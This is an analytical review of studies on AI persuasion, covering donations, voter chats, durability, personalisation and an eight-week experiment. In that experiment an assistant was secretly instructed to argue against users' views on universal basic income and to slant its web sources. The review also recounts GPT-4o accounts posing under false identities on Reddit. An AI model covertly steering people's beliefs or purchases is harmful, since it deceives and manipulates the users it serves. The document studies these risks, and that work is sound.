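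In the expert study's last experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective refers to the ratio of these increases (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2). The increases exclude what people would have given anyway, so the AI did not necessarily raise three times as much money in total.

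The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what each donation would achieve. That may be why it did well, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, from emotion to anticipated regret. These ratings may just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than setting up a monthly donation.

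### Voters and campaign advertisements

Effects are smaller when the subject is a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations favoring a candidate increased support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

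The model persuaded opponents more than supporters. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe this as roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. Most people have probably thought less about psychedelics policy than about Donald Trump, so a new argument would be more likely to change their minds.

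As in the other studies, facts and evidence were more persuasive than emotional appeals or direct calls to vote. The models had instructions to stick to the facts and mostly did, but Vargiu and Nai note that in every country the models made substantially more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a chatbot without asking it to.

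Comparisons between chatbots and advertising are more convincing when one experiment tests both. Chen and colleagues made such a comparison in August 2025, as part of two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Some participants watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video increased the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect of the models and Grok 4 the smallest, but Grok 4 still increased support more than the video did.

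An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than humans. But the comparison did not involve equal amounts of attention. The typical chat lasted seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, and participants were paid to take part. Outside a survey, a campaign can show a 30-second video to people who never asked for it, but getting them to discuss tuition fees for seven turns is much harder.

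### How long the effect lasts

Some of the change in people's views lasts at least a month. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, as did about a third of the effect in the American voter experiment.

The expert study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their three opinion experiments, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

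Even an effect of 1.9 points is evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since an answer given to please someone would be unlikely to last most of a year. The result also bears on the worry that fast, long messages persuade by leaving people no time to object. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect faded no faster, proportionally, than the humans' did. However, the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the estimate is only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

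About a seventh of the original effect remained. A campaign that wanted close to the full 13 points on referendum day would have to hold the conversation shortly beforehand or repeatedly return to the subject. None of these experiments was designed to test whether returning to the subject works.

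## Does adapting to the individual make the influence stronger?

Tailoring a message to the individual sometimes makes it more persuasive, but in the largest study it added less than half a point to an average effect of about nine points. A common worry is that an AI system will work out what kind of person it is talking to and choose the argument most likely to move them. Models can infer some facts about users fairly well, but this makes steering more dangerous only if those facts help the system write messages that persuade the user more than a good argument aimed at anyone would.

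### What a system can infer

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The percentages below are calculated from their reported results for each group.

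| | Correct if always guessing the most common answer | Correct guesses by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket (four options) | 40% | 52% |

When the model got someone's country or gender right, it had usually settled on the answer within the first 5% of their messages. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It identified only half of the women as women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group.

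Political views would be more useful to a campaign. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from posts on subjects other than politics. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.69 for users of a debating site and 0.80 for Reddit users, using the posts it was most confident about. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about sport or music. The Reddit users were popular contributors to partisan forums, though, so they were probably easier to classify than most people who use a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella found that voting preference was the hardest of six attributes to infer from the ChatGPT histories of a subgroup of 212 Indians.

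Results for personality are weaker. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained models on the ChatGPT logs of 668 people to place each person in one of three categories for each trait. The models beat chance in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reported accuracy of up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three categories were equally common. For *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared three models' readings of 555 interviews with the speakers' questionnaire answers, and also concluded that the models' ability was limited.

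A proactive system can draw out information about users instead of waiting for them to mention it. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that a GPT-4 chatbot judged personality best when instructed to draw out relevant information. A friendly question about someone's weekend could do this.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

Some of the best results for tailoring come from short political advertisements matched to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that matched advertisements were more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in three further studies, even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

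Tailoring to demographic facts has worked less well. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use data about each participant to write them a political message on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than untargeted ones. Teeny and Matz objected that this did not rule out effective personalisation by AI. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Teeny and Matz also argue that a fact such as someone's age won't help unless it matters to that person, and that personality or moral values are more promising. That would fit the results for advertisements.

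Argyle and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024 on immigration and on teachers expressing political views in class. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one based on the participant's earlier survey answers. All the approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message had no clear advantage. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they might have missed a smaller benefit.

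Tailoring can also backfire when the system is wrong about the user. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation requests with ones tailored to the reader and ones tailored to someone else. The requests tailored to the reader raised more than the generic ones in only one of the two studies. Those tailored to someone else did worst in both.

The accuracy of the inference therefore matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correctly tailored message gains 1 point over a generic one and a wrongly tailored message loses 2. Tailoring then helps on average only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it is right 76% of the time, as Llama was about gender, the average gain is 0.76 × 1 − 0.24 × 2 = 0.28 points. If it is right 52% of the time, as Llama was about age, the average loss is 0.44 points. An operator could avoid some of these losses by tailoring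 only when the model is confident.

Even correct information can be used badly. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts advised. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' advice. It told some participants that it would explain the arguments using their job, studies or hobbies, and added analogies to match.

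Personal references in a neutral tone made the assistant less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the plain assistant. Adding praise and emojis removed most of this difference, but the combination was still no more persuasive than the plain assistant. Decisions hardly differed between groups, and in each group 54–60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds.

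The personal references added about 21 words unrelated to the flood barrier, and they may have made the assistant seem to be trying too hard. The experiment is a fair test of announcing that an answer is personalised, but it doesn't test whether a system could choose better arguments for each person, because everyone got the same ones.

### GPT-4 in debates

The best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people took part in ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these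 facts to make its arguments more convincing.

The researchers compared how far participants moved toward their opponent's side on a five-point scale. The table gives the change in the odds of ending up agreeing more with the opponent, relative to debates between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
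| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

The widely quoted figure from this study is that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This is the same result converted from odds to a percentage (1.812 ÷ 2.812). It compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines any benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had.

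Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the benefit of the personal data. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a margin of error from −3% to +128%. Converted in the same way as the 64.4%, this means that personalised GPT-4 would beat ordinary GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a margin from 49% to 69%. Because that range includes 50%, which would mean no difference, the experiment suggests that personalisation helps but does not establish it.

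### Why a much larger study found so little

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* can estimate the benefit far more precisely. Its researchers randomly varied whether models had personal data, and tried three ways of using it:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the reason the participant had written for it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI.
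- They gave the same information to the scoring model that chose among possible replies.

Averaged over all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, which is one reason claim density is a better-supported explanation than personalization for why these systems persuade.

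The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the GPT-4 debates had a wide margin of error, which includes both small and large benefits. If the difference is real, the format may explain it. Participants in the debates argued a side they had been given, so their messages were a poor guide to what they believed, and GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. In the larger study, people discussed their own opinions for an average of seven turns. Someone who opposed a policy because of its cost would probably say so, and even a model without their profile could then address that concern. The personal data may have done little more than let the other models tailor their arguments sooner.

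The choice of comparison can also make personalisation look better than it is. Yazan and colleagues point to the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which an analysis after the fact ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a later experiment included a group that received no personalised replies, personalisation made no significant difference. In earlier work on debunking conspiracy theories, the AI tailored every persuasive conversation to the participant, so the results could not show how much the tailoring contributed.

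### Answering the objection just raised

A system can also adapt without a profile, by responding to what the user has just said. Suppose the assistant in a money-management app is promoting a savings account. It might mention shift pay to a user whose profile lists them as a nurse. Without any profile, it could still point out that the account allows instant withdrawals after a user says that the last time they saved, the car broke down and they needed the money back.

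Experiments that only add or remove a profile provide little evidence about this second kind of adaptation, because the model can respond to objections in both groups. But Rosenberg's comparison of a chatbot to a feedback controller depends on that kind of adaptation.

Comparing a conversation with a single message doesn't show the effect of responsiveness alone either. In the levers study, conversations persuaded people more than single messages did, but they also took longer and let the model make more claims. Argyle and colleagues tried a six-turn "motivational interview" in which GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own and worked with whatever participants raised. They had expected this approach to be the most persuasive, but it was not clearly better than the generic message.

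The closest test of adaptation during a conversation used physiological measurements instead of people's words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued aloud against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size after every turn and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants didn't know during the first two conversations that it could receive this information.

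In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.8 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.3 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, they moved toward its position in 53% of conversations with measurements and 26% of those without.

These are large differences, but accurate reading of people's reactions may not have caused them. When the researchers removed the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer a person's state and choose a tone, so the two versions of the chatbot behaved differently in other ways. On average, 68% of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it didn't. The version with the measurements may have been more convincing because it was more assertive. Giving both versions the same instructions, but sending one of them a different person's measurements,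 would help to settle this.

A similar design could test whether simply responding to what a person says makes the AI more persuasive. One group would receive replies written for them, and another would receive replies from a conversation with someone else who held the same opinion, matched for length and number of claims. None of these experiments did that, so the effect of answering a particular person's objection remains largely unmeasured.

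### Five days of personalised advice

Personalisation might have effects that take more than one conversation to appear, for example if people come to trust a chatbot that remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality.

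People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these changes. In a task after the last session, the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ones than the others did. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

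After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know things about a new user may feel intrusive. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may have made its advice less appealing. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

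Memory may also have encouraged people to reveal more. Personal disclosures increased over the five days in every group, but they increased faster in the memory group, even though its members didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. A system that learns more about a person would have more information to use in adapting to them later.

The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects. They also told the chatbots to use only what people had stated, which leaves out the guesses about personality or politics that worry many critics. Five days is short compared with the months or years some people spend with one assistant. The chatbots also had no product or opinion to promote, so the study can't show whether people who have grown close to a chatbot become easier to steer.

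## Does hidden steering change political views in everyday use?

In the largest test so far, hidden steering changed political views only slightly. For eight weeks, Velez and colleagues gave people an everyday assistant that secretly argued against their view on one policy. The assistant changed opinions roughly a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did. It rarely had a chance to make its case, and its arguments were brief.

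### The eight-week experiment

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, file upload and a voice mode. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. To get participants used to the new assistant, the researchers paid them for about four weeks to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip. They then randomly divided 3,160 people who had stayed active into three groups.

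| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the user's view | Neutral topic |
| Control | 1,106 | No such instruction | Neutral topic |
| Overt | 632 | No such instruction | Openly argued against the user's view |

The researchers picked universal basic income (UBI) because it gave the hidden instruction a good chance of working. Politicians rarely talk about it, so many Americans have no firm view, and it fits into ordinary conversations about jobs, money and AI. The assistant argued against each person's existing view on UBI, and the researchers chose a side at random for the few who were neutral.

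The researchers also tried to make the mentions frequent and natural. They replayed the opening messages of participants' earlier conversations under different versions of the instruction. On 100 of these messages, the model using the final version raised UBI 30% of the time when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it. During the experiment, a second model checked each mention. If it judged a mention in a reply's last paragraph to be forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

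In live use, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. The test messages came from the weeks of paid tasks, which included researching economic data, so they probably gave the assistant more chances to bring up UBI than people's own conversations did. The figures below are averages for the stealth group. The first and third are calculated from the study's totals.

| Conversations over the eight weeks | Average per person |
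|---|---|
| All conversations | about 65 |
| The user wrote something that could have led to UBI | about 18 |
| The assistant mentioned UBI | about 2 |
| The assistant argued the side it was given | 1.2 |

Openings were not especially rare, but the assistant used only about one in nine of them. Some of its mentions also did little to support its side. For example, when it argued against UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

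The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. All three groups got these features, and users could ignore them. Over the remaining three weeks, the share of the stealth group that had encountered UBI rose to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the new features would have taken 11 more weeks.

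That increase matters for proactive products because a system that sends a morning digest or suggests a question can introduce a suitable subject, while a system that only answers depends on the user to raise one.

### What happened to opinions

After the eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the assistant argued, compared with the other two groups (uncertainty range: almost exactly zero to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations (range: 0.31 to 0.41). On the imaginary ballot, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point and the overt effect was 21.

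There is much stronger evidence that any stealth effect was small than that one existed. The top of its range, 0.069, is less than a fifth of the overt effect, but the bottom is zero. The seven weekly surveys, each with one question about UBI, also detected no effect in any week and no clear growth over time.

Both models that participants could choose between were capable of persuading people about UBI. Before the experiment, the researchers tested the models in a separate survey of 1,000 people. One persuasive conversation moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Participants in the experiment mostly used DeepSeek, the default.

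### Why the effect was so small

Some people in the stealth group never heard an argument, but that explains only part of the gap between the stealth and overt effects. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the AI argued for the intended side. If each of those additional people had shifted their views as much as people did in the overt conversation, the group's average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, rather than the actual 0.034.

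As calculated earlier, the effect was only about 0.07 among the people the instruction reached. Failing to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion. The other factor of about five arises because the message had little effect on those who received it. So the fact that people rarely talk to chatbots about politics only partly explains the result.

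Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a whole conversation. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. That fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. A person who had asked about a car loan also had little reason to think much about an aside on national policy.

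The delay between conversation and survey is another likely reason. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, but someone in the stealth group might have read the argument weeks before the survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they answered. Among them, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 for those the instruction reached. Among people with an opening in the seven days before they answered, the estimate for those reached was 0.087. This pattern would fit an effect that fades quickly, but the researchers warn against treating the differences as causal because people chose when to have such conversations.

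If the stealth effect did fade before it was measured, the tenfold gap is partly due to timing. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect had faded as much, it would have been about 0.14, or four times the stealth effect instead of ten.

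It is less clear whether more exposure would have changed opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would be able to raise UBI. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions did not change more than those of the lowest third.

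Velez and colleagues treat this as a sign that the message did little even when people received it. But the comparison is a weak test of whether repetition works, because the groups differed by only about one conversation. Across the whole stealth group, 1.2 persuasive conversations per person produced an effect of 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. The comparison was too imprecise to detect a difference that small. It also can't show what 20 or 30 such conversations would do.

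### A hidden lean on a subject people were discussing

A side experiment on the same platform produced a larger effect from an equally hidden instruction. In late July, before the UBI test, Velez and colleagues randomly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

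People whose assistant had the one-sided instruction ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media than people who had a balanced conversation. That is five times the stealth effect on UBI and almost half the overt effect, but the topics differ, and the UBI effects were measured against a neutral conversation.

The assistant changed people's factual beliefs more than their policy views. People became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful, but support for banning under-16s from social media barely changed. The assistant was also instructed to encourage users to turn on web search, word its queries to find evidence of benefits, and feature the sources that supported those benefits, so a user who asked it to look up the evidence would have received a biased selection.

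The effect faded after the researchers removed the instructions. It was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and indistinguishable from zero (0.03) after about nine weeks.

Velez and colleagues regard this as close to an overt conversation because they told people what to discuss, but the participants did not know that the assistant had a side. The result suggests that hiding the objective does not by itself make persuasion weak. The UBI instruction was weak at least partly because it limited the assistant to brief remarks on a subject the user had not asked about. When a user brings up a political question and gets a full, slanted answer, the situation is closer to the social media experiment. The eight-week study gives little information about that case.

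### Did people notice?

People in the stealth group were more likely than those in the control group to say that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (by 0.11 in each case). These drops were about three times as large, in standard deviations, as the shift in opinion that the instruction produced.

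These differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The groups did not differ detectably in how much they trusted the assistant or how many messages they sent. But the researchers paid everyone who had at least ten conversations a week, so message counts don't reliably show how many people would have stopped using a commercial product.

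People noticed overt persuasion far more than hidden steering. The overt conversation raised ratings of how biased the AI was by 1.28 standard deviations, and of how much it was trying to persuade by 1.55. Velez and colleagues argue that if an operator had the AI raise politics more often or argue harder, the steering would be more effective but also easier to notice.

They tested part of this by taking 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generating a second reply to each, using the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. The advantage came entirely from cases where the overt instruction led the assistant to bring up UBI. No people rated these replies, so this is only weak evidence of how users would react.

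Participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users. Unlike people using a commercial chatbot, they had agreed to take part in a study, knew they might encounter persuasive information, and answered a question about UBI every week. The weekly question could have made the assistant's mentions of UBI stand out.

### Would a determined operator do better?

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. According to Velez and colleagues, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to UBI, so party loyalty is less likely to determine people's views on it than on many other issues. UBI also comes up more easily than many political subjects. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of participants' conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Payment kept participants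 using the assistant, and the added features directed them toward economic subjects.

In other ways, the researchers steered less strongly than a developer could. They limited the assistant to one brief mention per conversation and used only a system prompt. A developer could also train a model to persuade, which had a substantial effect in the levers study, or slant the sources that the assistant draws on. Participants had used this assistant for only a few weeks, while some people have used ChatGPT for years and may trust it more. In the experiment, the effect was larger among people who already trusted the assistant (0.060 compared with 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

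Eight weeks is also short. If the effect kept accumulating at the same rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of one overt conversation (8 × 0.36 ÷ 0.034). This assumes none of the effect fades, which the social media results contradict. The effect of a chatbot that mentions a subject every few weeks might therefore level off while still small, but no experiment has run long enough to test this.

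How much hidden steering changes political views probably depends most on the issue. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections, which fits the small changes in candidate support in the voter experiments. An operator with a specific aim may not be able to choose a subject like UBI, where views are easier to change.

### Small effects and very large audiences

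An effect too small to matter to one person can still matter across millions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country holds a referendum with 10 million voters. Half of them use the same assistant, and half of those users oppose the side that the operator prefers. The hidden instruction then has 2.5 million people to work on. (The experiment measured only arguments against people's existing views, so its result doesn't apply to those who already agree.)

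A shift of one percentage point among 2.5 million voters would move 25,000 votes from one side to the other. In a referendum with 10 million votes, this would change the gap between the sides by 50,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which would decide the result only if it were very close.

The margin of error on the ballot measure was wide, though, from −1.6 to 3.7 points. In this example, that means anything from a loss of 40,000 votes to a gain of 92,500. From this study alone, neither an operator nor someone trying to protect the referendum could tell whether the instruction would fail to help or would gain enough votes to decide the result.

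Velez and colleagues compare the stealth effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters feel about a candidate, which earlier research also found to be small. This comparison is only partly reassuring. Campaigns still spend a great deal on advertising, and a company that already runs a popular assistant could get an effect of similar size by adding a paragraph to a system prompt. A service with a billion users could do this in many countries at once.

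### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

Usage data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, show that users seldom raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at under 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before that year's American election. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May 2026, found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations, about as much as home furnishing.

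The share rises sharply when people are about to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers one week in late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the figures for Election Day.

| Share of US conversations on Claude.ai | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | over 5% |

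Even a small share of conversations can involve many people. At the September rate, a user who had 65 conversations, the average in the stealth group, would have a 28% chance of having at least one about elections or voting (1 − 0.9949⁶⁵). The true share of users who have one is probably lower, because some people talk about politics often and others never do.

Most of these users wanted information. In September, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about one in 10,000 American conversations, and Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. An assistant can still try to steer users by slanting its explanation of where candidates stand, without recommending any of them.

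Velez and colleagues argue that people who bring up politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and that their views are usually the hardest to change. This is probably true of views on parties and presidents. The argument is less convincing for views on a judge or a local ballot measure, which even an engaged voter may know nothing about. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding in such contests.

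David Rand, who worked on the levers study, gave an AI system an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum, asked which candidates best matched his values, and used the answer to help decide how to vote (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His friends in local politics agreed with his choices. But a voter who does this raises the subject, gives the answer full attention and asks for a recommendation, so the limits of few chances to raise politics and only brief mentions of it would not hold back a biased assistant. The voter's main remaining protection is what they already know or check elsewhere.

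### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Unlike chatbot companies, political campaigns can argue openly, but they first have to get people to answer. In 2026, some tried to do so with AI systems that text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for dealing with voters. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

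One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS that his team saw the technology as another way to make people feel listened to. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the political texting industry divided. Some expected the technology to transform campaigning, while others thought texts were annoying and AI would not fix that.

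The best available response figures come from a single campaign cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 exchanges of at least an hour.

Even a very generous estimate of the effect is small. If everyone who replied had changed their views as much as people did in the overt conversation about UBI, the campaign would have gained about 360 votes (1,700 × 0.21). The real figure would probably be far lower, since people's views of candidates are harder to change, and some of those who reply to a campaign already support it.

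AI persuasion may still be worth the money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The conversation itself costs very little, so most of the expense is probably in reaching people.

### Where is all the AI persuasion?

Tadepalli and Simon both argue that attention limits persuasive AI more than skill at arguing does. People in experiments have agreed to read long messages full of information. In everyday life, a persuader first has to get someone to listen, and Simon adds that changing an established view is even harder.

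Tadepalli also looks for real-world signs of AI persuasion and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, so if the ads had worked well, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign governments' efforts appear no more effective. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

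This evidence counts against very large effects but not against small ones. A shift of one point would be undetectable within a polling error of four, and many other things could have caused the error. Most of the spending went on advertisements, which AI makes cheaper to produce but which aren't conversations. OpenAI's reports can cover only the operations it caught, which may be the clumsier ones. Hidden steering by a chatbot company would not appear in any of this evidence.

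Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but describes one case of an apparent effect outside the lab. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The accounts appeared to be better at changing minds than 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had paid people to rate arguments that the same model wrote for similar posts, it came out ahead of only about 78%. The live accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim.

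Linch thinks this suggests that laboratory tests may understate what AI can do, because ethics rules prevent researchers from using the methods a dishonest persuader would. However, one percentage reflects real users changing their minds, while the other is based on contractors' ratings. The forum also supports the argument about attention, because everyone who posts there has asked to hear the other side.

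People may also resist a chatbot less than a person once they are talking to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought nothing they said could change its position. The difference may be smaller in politics, where questions such as tax policy are much more contentious than when to exercise.

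The argument about attention applies less to companies that run popular assistants than to campaigns, because the assistants' users already come back every day. Under the generous assumption above, texting 100,000 voters would gain about 360 votes. The stealth instruction's estimated effect of one percentage point would win over 1,000 of 100,000 users who started on the other side, though the true figure could be zero. The company would still have to give its users a reason to discuss a particular policy. In the eight-week experiment, a news story and a few suggested questions partly did this.

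## Can a chatbot steer purchases and personal decisions?

A chatbot can steer purchases and personal decisions, apparently more easily than it can steer political views. In the largest shopping experiment so far, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. Most of the people the chatbot steered did not notice.

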